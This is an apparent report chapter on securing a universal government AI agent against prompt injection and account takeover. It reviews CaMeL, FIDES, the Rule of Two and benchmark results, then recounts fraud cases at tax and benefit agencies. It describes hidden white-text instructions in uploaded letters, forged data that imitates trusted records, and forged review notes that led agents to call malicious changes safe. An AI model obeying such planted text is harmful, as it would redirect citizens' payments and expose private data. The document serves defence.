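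Supporters of a single agent with central defences can fairly say that models are quickly becoming more resistant to attack, and that a central team could install each better version everywhere at once. But the same record gives little reason to rely on the model alone. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should not depend only on making models more resistant. Willison also notes that these attacks have become much harder, but he still advises against using such an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. A stolen benefit payment or a leaked address can be irreversible.

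## Whether system design can limit what a deceived agent does

A universal agent would read millions of letters, so some hidden instructions would probably deceive it however good its model became. What the deceived agent could do would depend on the ordinary software around the model, which decides whether to carry out each tool call. This software can refuse a call without understanding the letter that led to it. Several research teams have built agents on this principle. The strictest designs stopped every attack in some tests, but they also kept the agents from finishing many of the tasks users gave them.

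### Three powers that are dangerous together

An agent is most vulnerable to data theft when it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send information out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named this combination. The attacker's text makes the agent fetch the private data and send it out, so removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the attack. Suppliers have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the routes for sending data out. But it can be hard to find every route, since even the web address of an image the agent loads or a link it shows the user can carry stolen data.

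Willison was writing about stolen data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to agents that change things. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes records or other systems, or communicates with the outside world.

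If a task needs all three, the agent should not work alone. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or there must be another reliable check.

A universal agent has all three properties by default. To handle Joan Pickering's claim, it reads her employer's letter (A), looks up her records (B) and changes them (C). Without A it could not read her evidence, without B it would know nothing about her, and without C it could only give advice. America.gov can read an uploaded PDF, but it seems to stay within the rule only because it cannot file an application, which a universal agent must be able to do.

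Meta allows an agent to exchange one property for another during a session if the change breaks the attacker's path. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) mathematically defines one such change, called a fence. The software keeps a set *C* of tools that the agent may use. When the agent reads untrusted text, the software removes every tool in a fixed set *R*, leaving *C* \ *R*. In the paper's example, an email summariser starts with *C* = {Fetch, Inbox} and *R* = {Fetch}. After it reads an email, only Inbox is left, so the software refuses any hidden instruction to use Fetch.

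The system could remove the tool for changing bank accounts as soon as Joan's agent opened a letter, and she could still change her account in a fresh session. But the agent would still need the tool for correcting her claim, because she uploaded the letter to make that correction. Splitting the work between one session that reads the letter and another that acts on a summary doesn't fully solve this, because the summary may contain the attacker's words.

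### Planning before reading

A design called CaMeL limits what a deceived agent can do by having it plan its actions before any model reads outside text. CaMeL builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which divides the agent between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. It stores its results under labels, which the privileged model can use without seeing the text behind them.

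In their 2025 CaMeL paper from Google DeepMind, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues identified a weakness in this arrangement. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. Anyone who can alter the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The agent then sends the document to that address, even though it is following the correct plan.

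CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, with one line to get the email, one to extract the address and one to send the reminder.
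2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an answer, which has to have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as coming from an email that an outsider could have written.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is not on a list of known addresses, it can ask the user.

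An attacker cannot persuade the interpreter to ignore the rule, because the interpreter does not follow instructions written in ordinary language. This is why Willison prefers CaMeL to filters that use more AI. If a filter catches 99% of attacks, an attacker can still search for one that it misses.

The division also protects privacy. The company that supplies the privileged model receives the user's request but not the documents. The quarantined model does a simpler task, so it can be smaller and run on the user's own device. A government could also run it on its own computers, so Joan's tenancy agreement would never reach the supplier of the privileged model.

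Debenedetti and colleagues do not claim to have solved prompt injection. Someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and users get tired when the rules refer too many decisions to them.

### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, is more flexible because it does not fix the whole plan at the start. It lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, but it controls which results the model sees (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

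Every piece of data has two labels, one for whether an outsider could have influenced it and one for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the software combines their labels. Trusted and untrusted text together count as untrusted. The permitted readers of the combined text are only those who could read both parts. If Joan, the tax office and the benefits agency may read her earnings, and Joan, the health service and the benefits agency may read her medical note, then a letter that draws on both may go only to Joan and the benefits agency:

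{Joan, tax, benefits} ∩ {Joan, health, benefits} = {Joan, benefits}

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides the text from the main model and shows the model only a name that stands for it. FIDES then allows an important action only if the model chose that action based on trusted data.

When the agent's next step depends on what a letter says, FIDES can put a question to a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, or three bits for eight options. An attacker can make the answer wrong but cannot fit a new instruction into it. The designers can therefore let the agent act on the answer even though it is based on an untrusted letter.

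The formal guarantee covers only information that moves directly from one place to another. Someone who could see the order of the agent's tool calls might still infer private information. For instance, if the agent contacted the disability benefit service just after reading a medical letter, the observer could guess something about the letter's contents.

### Joan's forged letter under these designs

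On Wednesday, Joan uploads the letter that seems to come from her old employer and asks the agent to correct her claim. In a system like CaMeL, the privileged model writes a plan from her request alone. The plan is to open the letter, extract the final pay as an amount of money, and put that amount in the claim.

The white text at the bottom of the letter may deceive the quarantined model, but that model can only return an amount of money. The plan has no step that changes a bank account, and the interpreter does not add one, so the criminal does not get Joan's benefit.

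The letter can still supply a false fact. If it states Joan's final pay as twice the real amount, the agent enters that figure, as she asked it to, and she may lose benefit she is due. A dishonest claimant could profit from a false fact without hiding any instructions.

Labelling each pay figure with its source can help limit what a deceived agent does. The benefits agency could accept a figure automatically only if it came from the tax office, and send any figure from an uploaded letter for checking. But the label shows only the source, so the software would still accept a false figure that an employer had given the tax office.

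An attacker can also disguise where a fact came from. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied text that imitates the layout of a trusted record. Email software gives a model each message as a set of fields, such as sender, subject and body, separated by punctuation. The attacker writes an email whose body contains text that looks like the start of another email from a different sender. The model may read this as two emails, although ordinary software still reads it as one. The trick often worked even when the punctuation was wrong, because models are much less strict about punctuation than ordinary software is. When the researchers tried this on ChatGPT and Claude, both named the false sender. Joan's forged letter could similarly include text that looks like a separate record from the tax office.

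Choi and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. With no added defence, GPT-5.2 followed hidden instructions in only 0.2% of tests, but attacks using forged data succeeded in 49.1%. A filter trained to recognise injections caught none of the 108 forgeries. The two-model design without tracking cut the success rate of forged-data attacks to 25.0%, and the strictest version of CaMeL cut it to zero.

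The ordinary version of CaMeL still let 23.1% through. The researchers traced this to a programming mistake that removed the "untrusted" label when the quarantined model extracted a value, and they reported it to CaMeL's developers. Mistakes like this can make a system fail even when its design is secure in theory.

### Security and unfinished tasks

FIDES stopped every injection that would have broken its rules, while the same model without protection allowed 152 of them. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that changed the wording of a text but not the agent's actions. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of whether an attacker can control the agent, but it leaves out some of the false facts that could harm Joan.

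Protection reduced the share of banking tasks completed from 98.8% with the unprotected agent to 52.5% with FIDES. A simpler agent under similar rules completed only 37.5%, so the hidden text and restricted questions recovered some of the loss. FIDES also completed more tasks with a better model. In the travel tasks, it completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, which made better use of the hidden values.

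Later comparisons show a similar trade-off. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared its own system with CaMeL and with Progent, which limits the agent's tools for each task. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 harder tasks that all require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. They also tested DRIFT, which plans first and then checks whether to allow departures from the plan. The table gives their results with GPT-4o.

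| Test | Design | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| | Progent | 24 of 629 | 59 of 97 |
| | SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 59 of 97 |
| Choi and colleagues, forged data | No added defence | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| | Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| | CaMeL, strict | 0% | 36.5% |
| Li and colleagues, changing plans | No added defence | 37.8% | 53.3% |
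| | Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| | DRIFT | 0.8% | 30.0% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's last result is the most worrying for public services, because the system was perfectly secure only by doing nothing useful. Li and colleagues note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need the agent to change its plan, so that benchmark makes designs that don't allow such changes look more useful than they are. Their own test was harsh on CaMeL because they told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, and CaMeL relies on that confirmation when its rules do not allow an action.

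Newer designs reduce an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks by less, though not with every model. *Kairos* (2026) reports average attack success rates between 1.3% and 2.7% on AgentDojo. Agents completed about 85% of ordinary tasks with two of the three models tested but only 32% with the other. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, also found low success rates against CaMeL and DRIFT with newer models. This is encouraging because the interpreter's rules should hold however much an attacker rewrites a malicious letter.

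*INFUSE* reports much less favourable results from adapting Progent and a CaMeL-like control to agents that type commands into a computer. Neither clearly reduced the influence of attacks on the five models tested, and Progent cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usable data. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. A likely reason for the poor results is that one command tool can do almost anything, so permission to use it barely limits what an agent can do.

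A government's agent might have to click through old agency websites. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work this way. CaMeL's privileged model writes a plan with alternative branches before anything appears on the screen, and the software stops if a check detects an attack. A separate tool for each official action would be easier to control, but agencies would have to build them first.

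### Letters that the agent has to act on

A fair objection to these designs is that a citizen-government agent often has to follow instructions in a letter. Joan may upload a bill or a request for payslips and tell the agent to deal with it. Her instruction then does not contain enough information for the agent to make a plan.

The tests support this objection. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules were meant to prevent. Li and colleagues included helpful instructions from third parties in all their tasks. Two of the three filters they tested could not distinguish these instructions from attacks, so the agents completed almost nothing.

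The best reply is to use the letter only to select an action from a fixed list. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who want to constrain agents so that they cannot solve "arbitrary tasks". For Joan's post, a quarantined model could sort each letter into one of eight types, such as a request for evidence, a bill, an appointment or "something else". The main model would see only the type. Officials would write and test a plan for each type beforehand, and letters marked "something else" would go to a person.

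A forged letter could still get the agent to choose the wrong plan, so the possible harm would depend on the worst plan on the list. An unnecessary request for payslips would waste Joan's time. A plan for changing her bank account would be dangerous, so the designers should leave it out and require Joan to ask for the change herself.

Fixed lists of actions probably suit public services better than shopping or programming, because agencies already use standard letters and forms. But they protect a universal agent less than one that handles a single benefit. A list long enough for all the services planned for Estonia's Bürokratt would include many more actions that a forged letter could trigger. The designers could keep the lists short by using Joan's request to select the service first, but then she would have to explain what the letter was about, and part of the agent's appeal is that she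 doesn't have to know.

A fixed list also needs exact rules for the details of each action. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) examines an AgentDojo case in which a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. A list of approved payees blocks payment to the attacker's account but does not stop an injection that pays an approved biller twice, so the software also has to limit the number of payments.

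### Permissions for one task at a time

Fixed plans make least privilege much more practical, because the software can determine which tools a task needs before it starts. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) recommends withholding dangerous tools until the task justifies them, so the model cannot attempt to use them. *AgentCap* (2026) describes software that checks every tool call and passes on only those the agent has permission to make.

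A permission has to specify more than which tool the agent can use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. A hidden instruction can cause it to send secrets in an ordinary-looking message. Joan's agent should therefore have permission to change the pay figure in her claim, not to edit claims in general.

Even narrow permissions can fail when the attack needs the same action as the task. If Joan had asked the agent to change her bank account, it would have had permission to do so when the attack came. A government could look for such gaps using the method in *Bounded Agents* (2026), which inserts the attacker's tool call straight into the agent's work, as if the attacker already controlled the model. This tests the permissions alone, regardless of how well the model resists deception.

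OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends permissions that expire soon after the task. These limit what a thief can do with a stolen key and stop an agent from using an old permission when a false memory resurfaces weeks later. They do little against the forged letter, because the agent could change the account seconds after reading it. The guide also warns that stopping an agent is different from cancelling its permissions. Another system may still hold a valid key after the agent has stopped.

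Limits on what an agent can read matter as much as limits on what it can do. OpenAI notes that requiring approval before a message is sent does not help if the agent has already read a sensitive record, and that disclosure cannot always be reversed. An agent that corrects a pay figure does not need Joan's new address. If the software withholds the address, a violent former partner cannot get it through that task, whatever the model does.

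### Spending limits, delays and separate notices

A spending limit is the most familiar control on a payment, and OpenAI recommends enforcing it in the payment system. It works well when the agent pays a tax bill or a fine. But in the most profitable attack on Joan, the agent changes one account number, and the benefits agency then sends her payments to the criminal every month. A spending limit would not prevent this because the agent spends nothing.

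The benefits agency would also need to limit account changes. It could allow each claimant one new account in a given period, and stop automatic changes if many claimants suddenly named the same account. A dishonest claimant or a patient criminal could stay below any fixed limit, so these limits would reduce the size of a theft more than the chance of one.

Delaying a change of payment account gives the victim time to object. If a new account takes effect only after seven days, and the agency keeps paying the old one until then, a criminal can't change the account in the morning and withdraw the money that afternoon. The delay would be a minor inconvenience for most people, but it could hurt someone who has just closed an account or is trying to keep money away from an abusive partner. Those people would need a faster route through an official who could check their circumstances.

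A delay protects Joan only if she learns about the change. A message in the same conversation is not enough, because the forged letter may influence what the agent tells her. An email may not be enough either if the agent sorts her inbox. One attack in the hidden-instruction competition made an agent mark an important message as read. The benefits agency has to send the notice itself, through a channel the agent cannot read or change.

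Joan's move makes this harder. A letter to her old address may never reach her, and an attacker may have given the agency a false new address. A text message to a phone number she registered before the move would be safer. But an attacker could change that number first, so the agency would also have to refuse to change both the number and the bank account within the same few days.

None of these controls depends on a language model recognising an attack, and each would work alongside CaMeL or FIDES.

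### Whether people check what they approve

When the rules cannot settle a case, most designs refer it to a person. Meta requires approval for agents with all three risky properties, but warns that a user may end up "blindly confirming" a request. Willison shares this worry and cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a fraudulent email in 2025 while jet-lagged.

Staying alert to fraudulent approval requests would be hard because they would be rare, so a careful check would almost always give the same answer as a careless one. If one request in 10,000 is fraudulent and Joan receives 20 a month, she would see a fraudulent one about once every 42 years on average.

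Agents may ask for confirmation often. In tests by Li and colleagues, agents frequently stopped to ask at steps such as requesting a one-time code by email. The agents completed so many fewer tasks as a result that the researchers instructed them not to ask.

Reading an approval request carefully may not protect the user if the agent wrote the explanation in it. Choi and colleagues attacked three programming agents that asked for approval before adding an outsider's change to a project. The attacker's text imitated the record of a review that had never taken place. The agents then described the malicious change as safe, so even a user who read every word had reason to approve it. Checking the change without relying on the agent would have revealed the attack, but the user had asked the agent for a review to avoid doing that work.

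In the same study, a second AI model meant to warn the reviewer did not solve the problem. It allowed 94 of the 108 forged-data attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It gave the right reason for only one of those referrals, and its explanations for the other 13 would have directed the person to something irrelevant.

These tests show how approval can fail, but they do not measure how often ordinary people approve requests without reading them. A government could measure this before launch by sending volunteers harmless false requests among their real ones and counting how many of the false ones they approve.

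Approval would work better if the benefits agency's own software wrote the request. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the record and the destination. Joan would then see that her benefit will go to an account ending in 9028 instead of 4471. She knows her account, so she can check this in a few seconds. She would be much less able to judge a request to change a technical code in her tax record, and asking her to approve it would mainly shift the blame to her.

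An official is a better reviewer when the claimant may be dishonest, or when the decision depends on facts Joan cannot check. But the official would need the original letter and an independent source, not just the agent's summary. Checking every letter this way would cost nearly as much as processing the claims by hand, so an agency would have to reserve such checks for the few changes that could do serious harm.

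## Account takeover when one login opens every service

Confirmation steps protect Joan Pickering only if the person logged in to her account is really her. An intruder who has taken it over can ask the agent to change her bank details and then approve the change. The intruder doesn't need to hide an instruction in a letter, and a design like CaMeL would carry out the request because it appears to come from the user.

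Criminals have repeatedly attacked the online tax accounts and shared logins that a universal agent would depend on, and official investigators have explained how the attackers got in.

### Ways into an account

The simplest way into Joan's account is through a password she also uses somewhere else. Criminals take usernames and passwords stolen from one organisation and use a program to try each pair on another organisation's website. This technique, called credential stuffing, works even if the government's own systems have never leaked a password.

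In phishing, the criminal uses a false message or website to trick Joan into giving up her login details. Scammers built a fake Diia site that stole data through a counterfeit app until the Diia team blocked it, according to УНН's *Мошенники маскируются под "Дію"* (2026). Services Australia, which runs the Australian government's shared login, myGov, deals with more than 300 scams a week that imitate myGov.

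Account recovery, which is meant for people who have lost their password, can also let in an attacker who answers the account owner's security questions or persuades a helpline to change the owner's phone number. An attacker can also defeat identity proofing by using someone's personal details to open an account in their name before they do.

Some governments keep the login separate from the records it opens. A criminal can then create a new login and link Joan's tax or benefit records to it. The agent also has credentials, called access tokens, that let it contact each agency without asking Joan to log in every time, so a thief who copies a token may not need her login.

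An attacker needs only one way into an account, so the risks from each route add up. Suppose the chance of a successful attack in a year is 1% through a stolen password, 0.5% through the helpline and 0.5% through a falsely linked account. If the routes are independent, the total chance of a takeover is about 2%. A perfect defence against stolen passwords would reduce it only to about 1%, and the other routes would probably become more dangerous as criminals moved to them.

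### Personal facts used as proof

In 2015 criminals used Get Transcript, an online tool run by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), to see other people's tax records. They had collected the taxpayers' personal details elsewhere, according to Accounting Today's *IRS still has work to do on authenticating taxpayers to use apps*. The tool also asked "out-of-wallet" questions, whose answers a thief would not find in a stolen wallet, but a criminal who knew enough about someone could still answer them.

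The IRS at first believed the attack affected about 104,000 taxpayers, according to Accounting Today's *IRS Didn't Help All Taxpayers Affected by 'Get Transcript' Data Breach*. By September 2016 the estimate was 724,000 accounts, according to *Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen Electronic Authentication Process Controls* (2016) by TIGTA, the inspector general that audits the IRS. The attack led to 252,400 potentially fraudulent tax returns. A past return would have helped the criminals make a false one look believable.

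Some attacks were hard to recognise even afterwards. The IRS missed 17,077 accounts because it did not consider access from several email addresses enough to suggest an attempted theft, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Did Not Identify, Assist All Potentially Affected Taxpayers* (2016). The agency took the tool offline in May 2015 and later stopped anyone from using one email address to open several accounts. It offered victims special PINs to protect their future tax returns but rejected TIGTA's recommendation to give them to another 79,122 people whose details criminals had used in attempts to get in, according to TIGTA's *Internal Revenue Service Did Not Identify and Assist All Individuals*.

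Ten years later, criminals used a similar method against HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax agency. They claimed false tax refunds through the accounts of about 100,000 people, mostly employees whose tax comes out of their wages. HMRC disclosed the fraud in June 2025 and put the loss at £47 million. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, raised the estimate to £49 million later that month, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HM Revenue and Customs on security and customer service* (2025). That averages about £490 per account.

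Ross Martin's *Unauthorised access of HMRC online accounts* explains that in most cases the criminals set up new logins for people who had no active online account. HMRC therefore wrote a separate letter for victims who had never used their online tax account and probably did not know they had one, according to its statement in ACCA's *HMRC repayment fraud*. HMRC locked the affected accounts, deleted the logins and removed false information from the tax records, and the taxpayers lost no money.

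HMRC officials told MPs that nobody had hacked the department. That is a fair point, but it offers little comfort to people who assume they are safe from an online service because they don't use it. If a government gave every citizen an account with a universal agent, criminals might be able to activate the accounts of people who had chosen not to use it.

### One login for two departments

The 2020 attacks on Canadian government logins are the closest test of a login that opens several services. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation of unauthorized disclosures and modifications of personal information* (2024) describes attacks on the Canada Revenue Agency's own login and on GCKey, a login shared by many departments, including Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC), which pays unemployment insurance. The attackers used about 26,000 tax accounts and 6,000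 ESDC accounts. They gained access to information on 34,000 people at the revenue agency and 14,000 at ESDC.

The departments had connected their sites with a feature called e-link, which let anyone logged in at one open their account at the other without a further check. The revenue agency was supposed to ask a security question when somebody used a new device, but ESDC did not ask one. A thief could therefore log in through ESDC and reach the tax records without answering a security question.

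The security question was a weak defence. A mistake in the revenue agency's settings let people bypass it for 20 months. After the agency fixed the mistake, the attackers returned with stolen answers as well as stolen passwords. They redirected existing payments to their own bank accounts and applied for new benefits.

Nobody took full responsibility for the shared login, GCKey. 2Keys, the contractor that ran it, proposed adding a second login check in 2017, at a cost of a fraction of a dollar per account. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets the government's security policy, declined because it was trying to buy a replacement. The government later cancelled that purchase. 2Keys did not know that departments were using GCKey to protect sensitive tax and benefit data. It detected signs of the attack on 26 July 2020 but did not notify the government's IT department until 4 August.

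A universal agent could repeat this problem on a larger scale. Its supplier might choose login checks that are strong enough for finding a form, and agencies might then connect services that move money. Each agency would also need to know how well the shared login was working, since it could no longer rely on its own login.

The attackers also opened more than 2,000 new ESDC accounts in other people's names, which required only a person's full name, date of birth, social insurance number and a parent's surname at birth. One victim later lost his job and could not get unemployment benefits because ESDC had already paid the maximum in his name to criminals. The government held him liable for tax on that money. Officials corrected his case only after the commissioner's office stepped in, about two years after the fraud began.

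### A new account linked to old records

Australia's myGov is a single login for 17 services, including Medicare, the tax office and Centrelink, which pays benefits. Each service keeps its own records, and users link them to their myGov account. This meant that a criminal could take control of someone's records by linking them to another myGov account, even if the victim had a strong password and kept their phone safe.

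The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Keeping myGov secure* (2024) explains how criminals exploited this design. Anyone could create any number of myGov accounts, each with an unused email address. To link a tax record to an account, the user had to convince the tax office that the record was theirs, usually by giving personal information that only they should know. Criminals who had stolen that information could link the victim's record to their own account. The ombudsman calls this "a side entrance" because most of myGov's security protected people's existing accounts.

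One victim's case shows how a weak check at one service can expose another. In early 2022 he discovered that somebody had linked his Centrelink record to a false myGov account. Services Australia closed that account and put a secret password on his record. Five months later a fraudster called Centrelink, where staff did not ask all the required security questions. The fraudster changed the victim's recorded address and bank account and claimed a disaster payment. A few days later somebody called Medicare, changed the victim's address there and ordered a new card. The victim said that the fraudsters then used his Medicare details to get into his tax record, file false returns and redirect the refunds.

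The Australian tax office cancelled false filings worth A$557.8 million over two years, according to iTnews' *ATO attackers filed $557 million in false claims*. The filings affected more than 15,000 people. The criminals received less than the total because the office stopped some filings before paying them. The office did not know how much of the total came from false myGov accounts.

Services Australia allowed several accounts per person because it reasonably did not want myGov to become a central database in which every citizen had a unique government number. Limiting each person to one account would make false accounts easier to detect, but someone would have to keep a list of who had one. The United States has promised not to create a central system of records, which could lead to the same difficulty if America.gov begins to act for users.

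Since the ombudsman's report, the agency has strengthened its checks on linking and added controls on sensitive updates such as changes to bank details, according to Services Australia's *Keeping people's information secure*.

### Canada and France in 2026

Misuse of individual taxpayers' information at Canada's revenue agency continued after the 2020 attacks. On 7 May 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation of unauthorized disclosures and modifications of taxpayer personal information* reported 42,755 confirmed cases since 2020. Thousands of the early cases had gone unreported for years.

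The agency could not say exactly how each attacker had succeeded. In a sample, the most common ways in were bank logins (which Canadians can use to sign in to their tax account), the agency's own online accounts, and telephone enquiries. Some criminals never opened an account. They could change a taxpayer's information by filing a false return or answering a call centre's questions.

During the years under investigation, people could change the bank account for their payments by telephone, among other ways. The agency has since closed some of these routes, and people now have to use their online account or their bank, or post a form if they cannot go online. This may protect Joan more than a longer password would, because it leaves fewer places where a criminal can redirect her money.

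A staff login can expose many more people than a citizen's. *French tax agency breach* (Stan, 2026) reports that an intruder used one stolen login to take records about 678,000 people from France's tax agency. The agency cut off the intruder without noticing the theft, then learned of it from a forum post in August 2026. *French Tax Data Theft Using Stolen Staff Passwords Went Undetected* (The Hacker News, 2026), apparently describing the same theft, reports that it went undetected for seven weeks despite monitoring by the tax agency and the national cybersecurity agency.

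Criminals can use data from thefts like this to impersonate people. Marks said the criminals who defrauded HMRC had gathered their victims' data through phishing, other organisations' breaches and illegal online markets. Criminals got Australians' details partly from thefts at Optus, a phone company, and Medibank, a health insurer. In Canada, a person registering for a tax account has to give amounts from a recent tax return. A thief who copies tax records in bulk may therefore obtain the facts that a government uses as proof of identity. Joan could not change her date of birth or last year's income as she could a stolen password.

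### Stealing the agent's own access

An access token works like a temporary pass. When Joan logs in and lets the agent handle her benefits, the login service issues a token. The agent shows this token to the benefits agency with each request, and the agency checks that it is genuine and still valid. With the simplest kind of token, the agency accepts requests from anyone who has a copy.

Even if Joan's login is secure, an intruder could copy the token the agent uses to act for her from the company that runs it. If that company stores tokens for a million people, the intruder may be able to use all of them without attacking any citizen's account. Joan might receive no warning of a new login, because the intruder uses the token instead of logging in. Changing her password might not help, since the token could remain valid until it expired or somebody cancelled it.

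Human representatives with access to many accounts pose a similar risk. The Canada Revenue Agency lets people authorise a representative, such as an accountant, to deal with their taxes. In 2020 attackers created new credentials for one representative's account and used it to access information about 36 businesses and more than 8,000 people, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The agency also let representatives add new business clients with only a weak check that the business had agreed, so the attackers could have used the account to reach more businesses.

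A universal agent would represent far more people, which makes short-lived, single-task permissions even more important. Designers can also tie a token to a secret key that stays inside a particular computer. The agency then asks for proof that the sender has the key, so a copied token won't work from another computer. This would stop a thief who had copied the company's files, but not an intruder who controlled the computer itself and could make it send requests with the right key.

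The benefits agency's payment delays and notices would still work as safeguards after a theft of tokens. A limit on the total number of changes to bank details would also help, because a thief with a million tokens has to use them quickly before somebody cancels them. Speed helps the thief much more when stealing information, because an agency may already have answered a large number of unusual requests by the time it notices them.

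### What an intruder gains from an agent

Someone who breaks into an ordinary government account has to navigate it themselves. The fraudsters in the Australian case had to deal with Centrelink, Medicare and the tax office separately. With a universal agent, an intruder could ask what payments Joan receives, when the next one is due and which accounts the agent can change. The agent could then fill in the forms as quickly as it does for her.

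The agent could also combine Joan's new address, her medical appointments and the hours of her training course, which would let a violent former partner work out where and when to find her. An intruder could ask for details that other organisations use to check identity, such as the amount on her last tax return, and then use them to take over her bank account.

Letting the agent help people who are locked out creates another risk. Suppose a caller tells it that Joan lost her phone in the move and urgently needs her benefit. If the agent can register a new phone number, the caller can take over her account just by persuading a language model. Human staff make this mistake too, as the call to Centrelink showed. But a criminal could rehearse the story on the agent, as with a forged letter, and then use the best version to get into other users' accounts.

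The agent should be able to explain how account recovery works but not approve a recovery. Ordinary software can check that the person has completed every required step, and it will not skip a question because they sound distressed. In this respect a well-designed agent could be safer than a busy helpline, but accounts would be safer only if the helpline followed the same rules, because otherwise criminals would phone it instead.

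### The case for one strong account

Supporters of a single login can argue that forty separate accounts give criminals forty places to try. Suppose each of Joan's forty accounts has a 0.1% chance of takeover in a year, and each takeover exposes one service. She would lose control of an average of 40 × 0.001 = 0.04 services a year. One login that opened all forty would lower that average only if its own chance of takeover were below 0.1%. At exactly 0.1% the average would be the same, but about one person in 1,000 would lose all forty services at once, whereas with separate accounts about one in 25 would lose a single service.

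The single login would therefore reduce the average loss only if it were taken over less often than a typical separate account, which better protection could probably achieve. However, the calculation understates the risk of a single login, because access to all forty services together can do more harm than forty separate intrusions, and a more valuable account attracts more determined criminals.

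It also exaggerates the safety of separate accounts, which contain an intruder only if their checks are really different. If Joan uses the same password for all forty, or if each agency asks for the same personal facts, a thief who gets into one may soon get into the others. The Australian victim lost control of his records at three services even though each had its own checks.

Alerts could be another advantage of sharing. In Canada, most victims discovered the misuse themselves and reported it to the revenue agency, sometimes long after it happened. A universal agent's operator could tell Joan immediately about a new device, a new link or an attempted bank change at any agency. These alerts would have to go to the same protected contact details as notices of bank changes. They would not reach someone who had never opened an account, unless the government used an address or phone number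 it already held.

A single place to freeze access also seems useful. Victims of the Australian frauds had to work out for themselves which service to contact. The myGov helpdesk was open in the evenings and at weekends but could not repair records at the separate services, which usually answered calls only during business hours. Services Australia runs both Centrelink and Medicare, yet it believed secrecy laws prevented one from warning the other about a customer's stolen identity. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was not convinced and recommended that Services Australia get outside legal advice.

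A shared freeze would therefore need legal authority as well as software, and it would have to leave essential payments running. Some Australian victims could not claim help with childcare costs until officials had investigated the fraud. A freeze on every service might protect Joan from the thief but stop her from renewing a prescription or reporting a change of income. An abusive former partner could also cut her off by falsely reporting her account stolen. A better freeze would block new bank accounts, address changes and disclosures but let existing payments continue to the old account.

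### After governments strengthened their logins

A second factor is proof, beyond a password, that someone is entitled to log in. It is usually something they have. The most familiar example is a six-digit code sent by text message. The code stops most credential stuffing, because a list of stolen passwords does not contain it. It is weaker against phishing, because a fake website can collect the code from the user and enter it on the real site before it expires.

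A passkey prevents this trick because Joan has nothing to type. Her phone creates two matching keys, keeps one private and gives the other to the government's site. At each login the site sends a random number, which the phone signs with the private key. The phone uses that key only for the web address where Joan created it, so a fake site at a different address cannot obtain a valid signature.

The table shows how well each method would protect against the routes an attacker might take. It assumes Joan turned off password login after creating a passkey, as Services Australia recommends. If she leaves it on, the criminal can still try her password.

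| Way in | Code by text message | Passkey |
|---|---|---|
| Reused password | Stops most attempts | Stops them |
| Phishing site | Can fail if the site passes on the code quickly | Stops the theft of a login |
| Weak account recovery | No help if recovery skips the code | No help if recovery skips the passkey |
| False account in Joan's name | No help, because the criminal registers their own phone | No help, because the criminal creates their own passkey |
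| Request by telephone | Helps only if staff ask for the code | No help unless the call also requires it |
| Stolen agent token | No help | No help |

Canada's results fit this pattern but do not prove it. The revenue agency made a second factor compulsory in October 2021. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada thought the lack of one might have contributed to the older cases. It could not tell how well the second factor worked once it was compulsory, because the agency had not recorded when each misuse happened. Of the 42,755 cases, 11,362 were reported after the agency's first large report in May 2024, but many of these could have happened before October 2021, since victims sometimes discovered a fraud years later.

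The routes criminals used are better evidence. The second factor for online accounts did not apply to telephone callers, who answered personal questions instead. The agency did not offer a one-time code for calls with its staff until February 2025, more than three years after it began requiring a second factor online. The commissioner recommended that the agency develop ways to measure how well its security works, and the agency agreed.

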